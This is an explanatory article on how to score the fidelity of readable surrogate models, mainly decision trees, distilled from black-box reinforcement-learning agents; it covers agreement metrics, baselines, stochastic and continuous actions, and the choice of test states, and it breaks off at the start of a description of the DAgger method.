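# Measuring how faithfully a surrogate model explains a black-box agent

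## What a surrogate explanation of an agent is, and what fidelity measures

A surrogate explanation is a simple, readable model that imitates a complicated one, so that people can study the simple model instead. In reinforcement learning, the complicated model is an agent, a program that has learnt by trial and error to act in an environment and collect reward. Its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, is usually stored in a deep neural network. Such an agent is called a black box when people can give it a situation and record its action, but can't read its strategy from the network's weights. The surrogate, often a decision tree, learns to reproduce the agent's actions, and fidelity measures how closely it does so.

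### From agent to tree

One example is cart-pole, a small control task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. At each step the agent receives the state, $s$, which is four numbers that the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide lists as the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The push is the action, $a$. Every step earns a reward of 1, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12° from upright, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

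A rollout is one run from start to end, and the horizon, $T$, is the number of decisions in it, here at most 500. The return is the total reward, which in cart-pole equals the number of steps in the rollout. A task like this, where the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy $\pi$ assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

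Suppose a deep network has learnt the task and an investigator wants to know how it plays. She runs it for ten episodes and records each state and the action the network chose, which gives a table of up to 5,000 rows, each with four measurements and a label, "left" or "right". A tree-fitting algorithm finds the threshold on one of the four measurements that best separates the left rows from the right rows, splits the table there, and repeats the search inside each part until nearly all the rows in each part have the same label or the tree reaches a size limit. The resulting rule might be to push right if the pole leans more than 1° to the right or is tipping rightwards faster than 0.2 radians per second, and to push left otherwise. This procedure is called distillation. The labels are the agent's own actions, good or bad, and no expert has corrected them.

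Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, followed the same steps with agents that play Atari video games. Those agents see raw pixels, and a tree built on pixels would be unreadable, so they first grouped adjacent pixels of the same colour into sprites (the ball, the paddle) and used the sprites' positions and velocities as features. For each game they recorded 25 rollouts and fitted an off-the-shelf decision tree. In cross-validation, the tree matched the agent's action in 98.7% of states in *Kung Fu Master* and 74.1% in *Boxing*. On five more rollouts not used for fitting, it matched in 99.9% of states in *Kung Fu Master* and 58.0% in *Boxing*. The top three levels of the *Breakout* tree all concern the paddle, and they partly encode that the agent keeps moving left when it is already moving left.

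A reader can explain one decision by following the single path from the root of the tree to the leaf that the state reaches. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, extract that path and use a language model to turn it into a prose explanation. Any errors in the tree carry over into that explanation.

### Four criteria, two of them in conflict

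Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks long before deep reinforcement learning, mostly from small classifiers, and their vocabulary has survived. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (1995), proposed four criteria for judging the extracted rules:

- fidelity: how often the rules give the same output as the network
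- accuracy: how often the rules give the correct output on unseen examples
- consistency: whether rules from different training sessions classify the same examples the same way
- comprehensibility: how easily a person can read the rules, measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each

The list looks like a set of virtues to pursue together. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that the first two pull against each other. Write $f_N(x)$ for the network's output on example $x$, $f_R(x)$ for the output of the rules and $h(x)$ for the correct answer. Over a test set $X$,

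$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr_{x \in X}[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr_{x \in X}[f_R(x) \neq h(x)].$$

Suppose the network is wrong on an example $t$, so that $f_N(t) \neq h(t)$. The rules lose accuracy if they copy the network on $t$, and fidelity if they give the correct answer. At 100% fidelity, the rules make all the network's mistakes and have exactly its accuracy. Several groups had reported rules that were more accurate than the network, and such rules must lose accuracy to reach 100% fidelity.

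Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm from the mid-1990s that builds a tree by querying a network as a black box. On a test of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where gene copying begins, the network classified 90.6% of the cases correctly and the tree 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7%. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures imply that the tree repeated about two in five of the network's mistakes and got the others right. Someone who studied the tree to learn where the network fails would therefore have missed most of the failures. On congressional voting records, where fidelity was 95.9%, the same calculation shows that the tree repeated more than four in five of the network's mistakes.

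In classification, if the rules and the network disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples (the disagreement rate, which is 1 minus fidelity), their accuracies can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound does not hold for agents.

### One bad state

Suppose the network in the cart-pole example has a fault. When the pole leans 10° to the right and is still tipping, the cart should move right to get back under it. The network, which was rarely trained on such states, instead pushes left until the pole passes 12°. This happens in one of ten recorded rollouts. That episode stops at 183 steps, after three wrong pushes in a row, and the other nine last the full 500, so the table has 4,683 rows and the agent's average return is 468.3.

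One surrogate copies all 4,683 actions, including the three bad pushes. A second copies all but those three, where it pushes right. When the second surrogate controls the cart, it recovers from the lean and reaches 500 every time. Its disagreement rate is 3/4,683, or 0.06%, so its fidelity is 99.94%. It scores almost 7% higher than the agent as a controller, but it is a much worse explanation than the first surrogate because anyone who reads it will conclude that the agent can rescue a pole leaning at 10°. The numbers are invented, but in general, leaving out a fault that is rare in the recorded states barely lowers a surrogate's fidelity.

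Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, carried Zhou's argument over to agents and found that it bites harder there. An MDP comes with no answer key. The leftward push above is "bad" only because of what follows it, and performance shows up in the return, never in a single action. Bewley therefore replaces accuracy with the surrogate's expected value,

$$\bar V_W = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_W}\left[V_{\pi_W}(s)\right],$$

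where $\pi_W$ is the surrogate's policy, $V_{\pi_W}(s)$ is the return it can expect from state $s$ onward, and $d_W$ is its visited-state distribution, that is, how often each state occurs when the surrogate is in control. A high value gives no assurance of fidelity, since the agent itself may be poor. Nor does an *equal* value: one cart-pole policy may hold the cart at the centre while another lets it drift to and fro, and both can score 500. Fidelity itself comes in several versions, depending on whether the test states come from the agent's rollouts, the surrogate's, or a hand-picked set.

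Matching an agent closely also doesn't guarantee the best performance. In earlier work on simulated driving that Bewley cites, the largest trees matched the driving policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test states, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In another case, a tree trained to copy an agent in a *Mario* game levelled off at a reward about 30% below the agent's, and adding another layer of depth did not improve it. The crash and reward results measure how well trees trained to imitate agents can control the car or the game character, so they give little evidence of how well the trees describe the agents.

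### Three purposes and what each one needs

Zhou resolved the conflict between fidelity and accuracy by asking what the rules are for. Some researchers extract rules *using* a network, as a means to an accurate, readable model, and they should drop fidelity from the four criteria. Others extract rules *for* a network that will stay in service, and they should drop accuracy. For them, a surrogate that outperforms the original is a bad result. Bewley makes the same distinction for agents, between building a white-box agent and interpreting a black-box one, and agrees with Zhou that there is no coherent middle ground.

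A surrogate meant to explain an agent should therefore maximise fidelity, whereas one meant to replace the agent should maximise return. The second cart-pole tree above is an excellent replacement. Bewley goes further and holds that someone interpreting an agent should not even consider running the surrogate in the environment. That seems too strict. A tree that averages a return of 500 where the agent averages 468 must follow a different policy somewhere, and an investigator would want to know that, particularly when the fidelity score is 99.94%. However, she should not count the higher return as a point in favour of the tree as an explanation.

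Proof is a third purpose, and neither average serves it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distilled networks into decision trees because existing tools can check a tree's properties far more cheaply than a network's. Their cart-pole tree earned the maximum reward, and they computed a region of states from which it provably brings the system back to its goal. If an operator then runs the tree, the network's behaviour no longer matters. If the network stays in control, the proof reaches it only with the help of a *bound* on disagreement: a guarantee that within a stated region the two never choose different actions, or that their differences stay within limits that the proof can absorb. An average of 99.94% is no such guarantee, since the remaining 0.06% may sit exactly where the pole falls. (Bewley reads the 2018 proofs as claims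 about the network and doubts them on that ground; Bastani and colleagues state them for the tree.)

### Matching actions and matching reasons

A tree can match the agent's action in every recorded state and still choose its actions for different reasons. In cart-pole, a pole that leans right is often also tipping right, so a tree that uses the angle can agree with a network that responds only to the angular velocity. Faithfulness of reasons means that the surrogate uses the features and rules on which the agent's decisions depend, and it needs a separate test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree does not explicitly model causality. To check whether their surrogate was giving right answers for the wrong reason, Sieusahai and Guzdial altered the sprites that mattered most to it and recorded whether the agent's action changed. The action changed in only 40.6% of cases in *Asterix*,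 where the tree had matched 95.7% of the agent's actions, but in 86.0% of cases in *Boxing*, where it had matched 74.1%. The alteration test used an ensemble of trees instead of the single tree, so the two measures are not strictly comparable, but the results give no reason to think that one can be inferred from the other.

### Agreement on a sample and equality on every input

All the scores so far count matches on a finite list of states. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) call surrogates judged this way "empirical". They call a surrogate $g$ "faithful" if $g(x) = h(x)$ for every input $x$ in the domain of interest, where $h$ is now the original model. This property, more plainly called functional equivalence, is stronger than fidelity on a sample and different from faithfulness of reasons as defined above.

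Functional equivalence is achievable for some models. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that converts an ensemble of decision trees into a single tree of minimal size with identical outputs. This takes a lot of computation. Even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. A related technique for shrinking ensembles searches for an input on which the small model and the original disagree, adds that input as a constraint, and solves for the small model again, repeating until no such input remains.

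A deep policy over continuous states often presents a more basic obstacle, because the surrogate cannot represent the policy exactly. Suppose the cart-pole network in effect pushes right whenever the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is positive. On a plot of those two quantities, the border between "left" and "right" is a diagonal line. An ordinary decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so its borders run parallel to the axes and it can only follow the diagonal as a staircase. Adding leaves makes the steps finer but the tree harder to read, and no finite number of leaves removes the steps.

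Some weaker demands fall between the two extremes, such as requiring equality only on plausible inputs or only inside a box around one state of interest. In cart-pole, a natural box has the pole within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the center, because the agent never has to act outside those limits. Equality throughout that box would also answer much of the question about reasons. Changing the angle while holding the angular velocity fixed produces another state, and the two policies would respond alike as long as that state is in the box. Agreement on the 4,683 recorded states does not support the same inference, because the angle and angular velocity seldom vary independently in ordinary play.

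## Scoring agreement on single decisions

The obvious measure of how well a surrogate matches an agent on a chosen list of states, $s_1, \dots, s_n$, is the share of states in which both take the same action, though this share can be high even for a surrogate that explains nothing.

### Matches, recall and kappa

Write $\pi(s)$ for the agent's action in state $s$ and $\hat\pi(s)$ for the surrogate's. The agreement $A$ and the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ are

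$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s_i)=\pi(s_i)\}, \qquad \varepsilon = 1-A,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, use this formula to score surrogates of agents that play Atari games. It assumes that both policies give a single action in each state and that all mismatches are equally serious. (Cost-weighted scores drop the second assumption.)

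Suppose an agent that drives a car has two actions, straight and brake, and in 1,000 recorded states it drives straight 950 times and brakes 50 times. A surrogate that never brakes agrees with the agent in 95% of these states, but studying it teaches nothing about when the agent brakes.

Scoring each action separately reveals the problem. The recall for action $a$ is the share of the agent's $a$-states in which the surrogate also chooses $a$, and balanced agreement is the plain average of the recalls over the $K$ actions that the agent uses:

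$$R_a = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{\pi(s_i)=a,\ \hat\pi(s_i)=a\}}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{\pi(s_i)=a\}}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_a R_a .$$

The never-braking surrogate has a recall of 100% for straight and 0% for brake, so its balanced agreement is 50%. A better surrogate brakes in 40 of the agent's 50 braking states and also in 20 states where the agent drives straight. Its agreement is $(40+930)/1000 = 97\%$, only two points higher, but its recall for braking is 80% and its balanced agreement is 88.9%. With only 50 braking states, a standard 95% interval for that recall runs from about 67% to 89%. The true uncertainty is larger, because neighbouring states in a rollout resemble each other.

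Balanced agreement gives the 50 braking states as much total weight as the 950 others, so each false alarm lowers the score only slightly. A surrogate that brakes in all 50 and in 95 others scores 95.0%, although the agent does not brake in about two thirds of the states where the surrogate does. Balancing the training data can introduce the same bias. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) copied a network that drives an underpowered car up a hill, after balancing the data so that each of the three actions appeared equally often. A tree trained on such data gets more examples of the rare actions, but it may also choose them too often in ordinary states.

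Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two unrelated policies would reach by chance. Let $q(a)$ be the share of states in which the agent chooses $a$, and $\hat q(a)$ the surrogate's share. If the two chose independently at those rates, they would match with probability $p_e$:

$$p_e = \sum_a q(a)\,\hat q(a), \qquad \kappa = \frac{A-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Researchers often use it to compare a model's outputs with correct labels, as in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), but it works equally well for comparing two models. *Recipient Profiling* (2024) reports kappas of 0.46 to 0.61 between language models trained to guess the gender of a message's recipient.

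For the never-braking surrogate, $p_e = 0.95\times 1 + 0.05\times 0 = 0.95$, so its kappa is 0. The better surrogate brakes in 6% of states, which gives $p_e = 0.95\times 0.94 + 0.05\times 0.06 = 0.896$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.97-0.896}{1-0.896} \approx 0.71 .$$

The jumpy surrogate gets 0.47, so kappa and balanced agreement rank the last two surrogates in opposite orders. The right order depends on whether a missed braking or a false one would mislead the reader more.

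Kappa also changes with the mix of states. Suppose the better surrogate keeps its recalls of 80% and 97.9%, but the agent is on an empty motorway and brakes in only 0.5% of states. Agreement rises to 97.8%, but kappa falls to 0.26. Kappas are therefore comparable only when they are computed on the same list of states. If both policies always choose the same single action, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. This happened with one ReShap agent, which every surrogate matched trivially.

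### Baselines

Kappa sets its zero at an unrelated guess, which is easy to beat. The same formula works with the agreement $A_0$ of any rival in place of chance:

$$S = \frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

$S$ is the share of the rival's mismatches that the surrogate removes. The simplest rival always picks the agent's most frequent action. In this case, that rival is the never-braking surrogate, with $A_0 = 0.95$, so the better surrogate's 97% agreement gives $S = 0.40$.

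A stronger baseline repeats whatever the agent did one step earlier. Cars brake for several steps at a time, so suppose the 50 brakings form five runs of ten. The baseline is then wrong on the first step of each run and on the first step after it, ten times in all. It scores 99.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.89, well above the better surrogate, but it gives no information about why the agent starts to brake.

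| Rule | Agreement | Recall for braking | Balanced agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 95.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Better surrogate | 97.0% | 80% | 88.9% | 0.71 |
| Jumpy surrogate | 90.5% | 100% | 95.0% | 0.47 |
| Repeats the agent's last action | 99.0% | 90% | 94.7% | 0.89 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to a surrogate, which may not receive the agent's last action as the repeating rule does. But many state descriptions include indirect evidence of that action, such as a velocity, and the *Breakout* tree described earlier partly encodes the persistence of the agent's actions. *ProtoX*, a method that explains an agent through typical example states, deliberately uses this persistence by learning to treat states as similar if they occur close together in time and receive the same action. Its high reported fidelity would be easier to interpret alongside the repeating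 rule's score. An investigator can also score only the steps at which the agent changes its action, where the repeating rule is always wrong.

Neither of these rivals is built with any knowledge of the task. Two capable policies will agree in many states simply because both are capable, and a surrogate may match the agent for that reason alone. With classifiers, researchers can estimate this effect from accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of examples by chance. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give a similar case with three independently trained models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The first can agree with the third on at most 60% of examples, and the second must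 agree with it on at least 70%, though neither is a copy of it.

An agent's environment doesn't supply the correct actions needed to compute such a figure, but a second training run can provide an estimate. Stanton and colleagues' control for classifiers applies directly to agents. A second agent is trained by the same method from a different random start, and a surrogate is distilled from it in the same way. The control is how often this surrogate matches the first agent. If the first agent's own tree matches the first agent in 92% of states and the second agent's tree matches it in 91%, the first tree has captured almost nothing particular to the first agent. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports fidelity in a similar form, as the gain over a control student trained on the same amount of data. Training a second agent is expensive, and an outsider who can only query the first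 may be unable to do it.

Sometimes the second run sets a baseline that no surrogate can beat. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found sets of policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ internally, for example in the features they rely on. Counting matching actions could not identify which of those policies a surrogate came from.

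### Actions with the same effect

Atari's full set has 18 actions, which are joystick directions with and without the fire button. Many games need only some of them. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) lists default subsets of between 6 and 10 actions for four games. The smallest contains only left, right, fire, their combinations and doing nothing. In a game where the player's ship moves only sideways, "right" and "up-right" have the same effect. An agent given the full set may split its rightward moves evenly between the two. A surrogate that always predicts "right" would then match only half of those moves, even though the ship moves the same way each time.

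The remedy is to merge such actions before counting. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats two actions as equivalent in a state if, in an environment without randomness, they lead to the same next state. Let $[a]_s$ be the set of actions equivalent to $a$ in $s$. Merged agreement is then

$$A_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s_i)\in[\pi(s_i)]_{s_i}\}.$$

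When transitions are random, two equivalent actions must give every next state the same probability. They must also earn the same reward, whether transitions are random or deterministic. Equivalence can vary from state to state. For example, pushing left is the same as doing nothing when a wall is in the way. An investigator with a simulator can test for equivalence by restoring a state and trying both actions. Without a simulator, she needs a learnt model of the environment, and errors in that model affect the score.

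Scores from different action sets are hard to compare even after merging. In a grid world, *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) found that the gap in performance between a surrogate tree and the original policy shrank as the number of actions grew. One explanation in the paper is that a wrong choice among four directions sends the agent somewhere completely different, while a wrong choice among many may be almost right. A surrogate that agrees with the agent on 90% of decisions may therefore imitate it more closely if there are 18 actions than if there are four.

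### Near-ties

Two actions can have different effects and still be almost equally good. Many agents estimate each action's Q-value, the expected return from taking that action now and following the agent's policy afterwards, and choose the action with the highest estimate. When the two highest estimates are nearly equal, a small error in either can determine which action the agent chooses.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, show how much variety this can produce. Their smallest test is a chain of eight decisions with two actions each. One action succeeds with probability 0.52 and the other with 0.48, and a failure ends the episode. They estimated the probabilities from 40 trials per action and computed the best policy. Repeating this 500 times gave 168 different policies out of a possible 256. When they instead picked the first action, in a fixed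 order, whose estimated Q-value was within 0.03 of the best, the number fell to 12. On a five-by-five grid, a tolerance of 0.02 reduced the number from 465 to 56.

Large networks change their choices just as readily. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared Atari agents before and after a single training update and found that the preferred action changed in roughly 10% of states. In *Pong*, it still changed in about 5% of states late in training, when the agent's performance had stopped improving. The switches were not mostly between equivalent actions. Training methods that widen the gap between the best Q-value and the next reduced the switching substantially, which suggests that near-ties cause much of it. A tree that matches such an agent in 99% of states may match the same agent one update later in only about 90%, so the investigator should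 state which saved version the tree describes.

One way to score near-ties is to count a match whenever the agent's Q-values for its own action and the surrogate's differ by at most a tolerance $\tau$. This requires Q-values, which a black-box agent does not supply. Small losses also add up. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that a planner that accepts any action within $\tau$ of the best loses at most $\tau T$ over $T$ decisions, so a tolerance of 0.01 could reduce the return by up to 5 points over 500 steps. A tolerant score also counts some wrong predictions as matches. If the agent always turns left at a fork where right would do equally well, a surrogate that turns right loses no return but mispredicts the agent. It makes sense to report the strict score first and the tolerant one beside it.

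### Policies that choose at random

A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, $\pi(a\mid s)$, and draws from those probabilities. Two measures compare such policies without drawing any actions. Schaul and colleagues use the total variation distance, and Stanton and colleagues the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{TV}(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a\mid s)-\hat\pi(a\mid s)\right|, \qquad D_{KL}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

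Both measures are then averaged over the list of states. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move between actions to turn one policy into the other, and runs from 0 to 1. When both policies are deterministic, its average is the disagreement rate $\varepsilon$.

KL divergence ranges from 0 to infinity. It is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to an action that the agent sometimes takes. This happens easily with trees, because a leaf's probabilities are usually the action frequencies in its training rows. If the agent brakes 1% of the time in a leaf whose training rows contain no braking, total variation is 0.01 and KL is infinite. Adding a small count for every action keeps KL finite, but the score then depends on the size of that count.

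Goel and colleagues use two examples to show that comparing only the most likely actions ignores how much the probabilities differ. Outputs of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) count as a complete disagreement because their most likely actions differ, although their total variation distance is 0.02. Outputs of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) count as a match because the same action is most likely in both, although their distance is 0.48.

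For the driving agent, this loss could be serious. Suppose the agent brakes with probability 0.4 at each step in fog, and its most likely action is always to drive straight. A surrogate that always drives straight in fog then scores 100% when compared with the agent's most likely action. But over ten foggy steps with independent draws, the agent brakes at least once with probability $1-0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%.

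Comparing actions drawn from the agent does not solve the problem. The never-braking surrogate matches them 60% of the time, more often than an exact copy of the agent, which makes its own draws and matches only $0.6^2+0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. The probabilistic agreement $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat\pi(a\mid s)$, which Goel and colleagues use as one ingredient of a similarity measure for language models, has the same problem. It gives almost the same value, about 0.50 and 0.51, to their two pairs. Total variation correctly ranks the exact copy, at 0, as closer to the agent than the never-braking surrogate, at 0.4.

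If the agent returns only an action, the investigator can query it repeatedly in the same state and estimate each action's probability from how often the agent chooses it. With a hundred queries, the estimate of a probability of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the operators always have the agent take its most likely action, the policy to be explained is deterministic and there is no need to estimate probabilities.

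### Continuous actions

A steering angle is a number, and two policies will almost never choose exactly the same one. The usual scores are the mean squared error and $R^2$:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\pi(s_i)-\hat\pi(s_i)\right)^2, \qquad R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \left(\pi(s_i)-\hat\pi(s_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(\pi(s_i)-\bar\pi\right)^2},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the agent's average action. MSE depends on the units, so an agent that controls both steering and throttle needs a common scale before the two errors can be added. $R^2$ has no units and comes with a baseline: a surrogate that always outputs the agent's average action scores 0. But a few sharp bends can supply most of the variance in the denominator, and a surrogate that handles those bends well can then score highly while getting the small corrections on straight roads wrong.

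Squared error also treats a value halfway between two actions as a compromise between them. Suppose the agent swerves 30° left or 30° right around an obstacle, equally often, depending on a cue the surrogate does not use. The surrogate with the lowest squared error steers at 0°, straight into the obstacle. This makes even less sense for action numbers, which are only labels. Qian and colleagues tried a linear regression that predicted the action's number, rounded to the nearest valid one. In *RoadRunner*, which has 18 actions, the resulting player earned essentially nothing.

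Rank correlation does not depend on scale, so it cannot detect errors of scale. *Petal-X* (2024) replaces a cardiovascular risk score with a linear formula and measures fidelity by Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the patients. That suits a doctor who wants to know who is at greater risk. But a surrogate driver that turned the wheel half as far as the agent in every state would have a perfect rank correlation, even though it would turn too little to stay on the road in bends. (Its $R^2$ would be 0.75 if the agent's average angle were zero.) To judge how much fidelity is enough, *Petal-X* more usefully compares the formula with the printed charts that already approximate the score.

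### A high R² that leaves out the network's advantage

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested what a high $R^2$ to a network implies about the network's predictions. The experiments use networks that predict numbers from tables of data, not agents, but the score is the same. Eshbaugh's linearity score is the $R^2$ between a network $f$ and the linear function $g$ that best imitates it:

$$\lambda(f) = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}.$$

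Each experiment compares the network, its linear surrogate and a linear baseline fitted directly to the data. On an artificial wave-shaped curve, $y = x\sin x$ plus noise, the network reached an $R^2$ of 0.98 on the true values, while the baseline and the surrogate both scored about −0.01. The surrogate's fidelity to the network, $\lambda$, was also −0.01, which correctly indicated that the surrogate was a poor substitute for the network.

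For medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network with $\lambda = 0.92$, meaning that it reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's output. Most people would call that high fidelity. But against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, the linear baseline 0.78 and the surrogate only 0.67, so the surrogate kept none of the network's advantage over a linear model.

Part of this follows from geometry. If the baseline $b$ and the surrogate $g$ are exact least-squares fits on the same data, then

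$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-g)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-b)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[(b-g)^2\right],$$

so a linear surrogate can never predict better than the linear baseline, however closely it follows the network. The experiment adds a sense of scale, since the missing 8% was enough to contain the whole advantage. The *size* of the surrogate's shortfall is harder to accept. In the exact case, $b-g$ is the linear part of the network's own error. A drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would mean that a simple linear correction could raise the network from 0.87 to 0.98. So easy an improvement seems unlikely, and the fitting procedure or the test sample probably accounts for some of the gap.

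In the last experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices in districts from the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity to the network, $\lambda$, was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth, even though its root mean squared error was 0.199 higher than the network's 0.519 in the middle range and 0.086 lower than the network's 0.927 in the richest tenth. In the poorest tenth, $\lambda$ fell to 0.289.

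Someone who wants to explain the network can reply that a good surrogate should copy the network's faults too, as Zhou argued for extracted rules. On this view, the surrogate's better predictions in the richest tenth are a defect. Stanton and colleagues also give interpretability as one reason to pursue fidelity for its own sake, and Eshbaugh accepts that fidelity is informative about a model's behaviour.

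The reply is right about the target, and work on distillation supports treating fidelity and accuracy as separate goals. When Stanton and colleagues enlarged the training set for a student network with the same design as its teacher, the student's fidelity rose and its accuracy fell. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance in language models, while *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found a strong positive correlation for students trained on small datasets. Because these results vary so much, a surrogate's accuracy cannot serve as evidence for or against its fidelity.

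However, the missing 8% is also part of the network's behaviour. The insurance surrogate shows roughly what the network predicts for a typical customer, but it shows nothing about what the network does that a linear formula could not, even though the surrogate was fitted to the right target. Scoring the surrogate only on the cases where the network and the linear baseline differ most would test whether it captures that behaviour. For the driving agent, the corresponding cases are the five moments at which it starts to brake.

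## Choosing the states on which to measure agreement

Every score in the previous section is an average over a list of states, so a different list can give the same agent and surrogate a different score. Let $d(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ under some rule for picking test states. Agreement is then

$$F_d = \sum_s d(s)\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\}.$$

The two policies determine the indicator, and the investigator determines $d$. A claim of "97% fidelity" means little until someone describes the states.

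### The agent's states, the surrogate's states and selected states

Bewley distinguishes three scores. $F_B$ averages over $d_B$, the distribution of states the black-box agent visits. $F_W$ averages over $d_W$, the distribution of states the surrogate visits. $F_{\text{interesting}}$ averages over states the investigator selects because they strongly affect the return or bear on a particular question about the agent.

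Suppose a car starts each 200-step episode in its lane. At every step in the lane, there is a 1% chance that a gust pushes it onto the verge. The agent drives straight in the lane and steers back from the verge, which takes one step. The surrogate drives straight everywhere, so after the first gust it stays on the verge until the episode ends.

When the agent drives, about 1% of the states are on the verge, and $F_B$ is 99.0%. When the surrogate drives, the chance that it is still in the lane at step $t$ is $0.99^{t-1}$, so

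$$F_W = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{t=1}^{200}0.99^{\,t-1} = \frac{1-0.99^{200}}{200\times 0.01} \approx 43.3\%.$$

If the investigator wants to know how the agent recovers from a gust and selects only verge states, $F_{\text{interesting}}$ is 0%.

$F_B$ measures how often someone who has studied the surrogate would correctly predict the agent's next action while the agent is in control. $F_W$ measures how often the agent would have acted the same way as the surrogate while the surrogate is in control. This matters to anyone who plans to replace the agent with the surrogate or who watches the surrogate's rollouts to learn about the agent. $F_{\text{interesting}}$ measures whether the surrogate can be used to answer the question for which the investigator chose the states.

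$F_W$ can also be the highest of the three. Suppose the agent leaves a motorway at step 20 and spends the other 180 steps in town, where the surrogate matches 70% of its actions. The surrogate misses the exit and continues along the empty motorway, where the agent would also drive straight. On this route it differs from the agent only at the exit, so $F_W$ is 99.5%, while $F_B$ is 72.5%.

Bewley treats $F_B$ as the default for interpreting an agent. This seems right, since people will encounter the agent in the states it visits itself, but the gust example shows that $F_B$ should be reported together with a score on selected states. The investigator should select those states before she sees any results, or she may pick ones where the surrogate does well.

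Measured gaps between $F_B$ and $F_W$ are smaller than in the gust example but still large. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a small model distilled from a teacher that plays a game with enemies and limited ammunition. The model chose the teacher's action in 98.4% of the states from the teacher's play and 88.8% of the states from its own play, so its error rate was about seven times as high on its own states. Wrong choices may not account for all of the drift, because the model also repeats its last action whenever the game moves on before it has made a decision. The comparison leaves out decisions made after the ammunition has run out, when the teacher keeps choosing "fire" to no effect. This is reasonable for judging play, but someone explaining the teacher would want to include those states because they show that it ignores ammunition.

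*Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for a surrogate of language-model agents that trade in a simulated stock market. Each decision depends partly on what the agent wrote and did earlier in the day. Balanced agreement was 83.5% when the surrogate received the agents' recorded history and 77.8% when it used its own.

A surrogate can perform as well as required while visiting different states from the agent. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree's output closely followed that of a pole-balancing network on identical recorded states. When the tree controlled the pole itself, it completed all 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps, but the pole kept swinging between two angles, whereas the network held it almost still. For the same reason, plotting both policies' actions against time is a poor test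 of fidelity. Bewley criticises such a comparison of two car-following controllers because the two end up in different states after a while, so their actions at step 100 can differ even if both would choose the same action in each of those states.

### Training on the surrogate's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to stop imitators from failing in states that their training data lacked. Applied to a surrogate tree, it works as follows:

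1. The investigator distils a first tree from some of the agent's rollouts.
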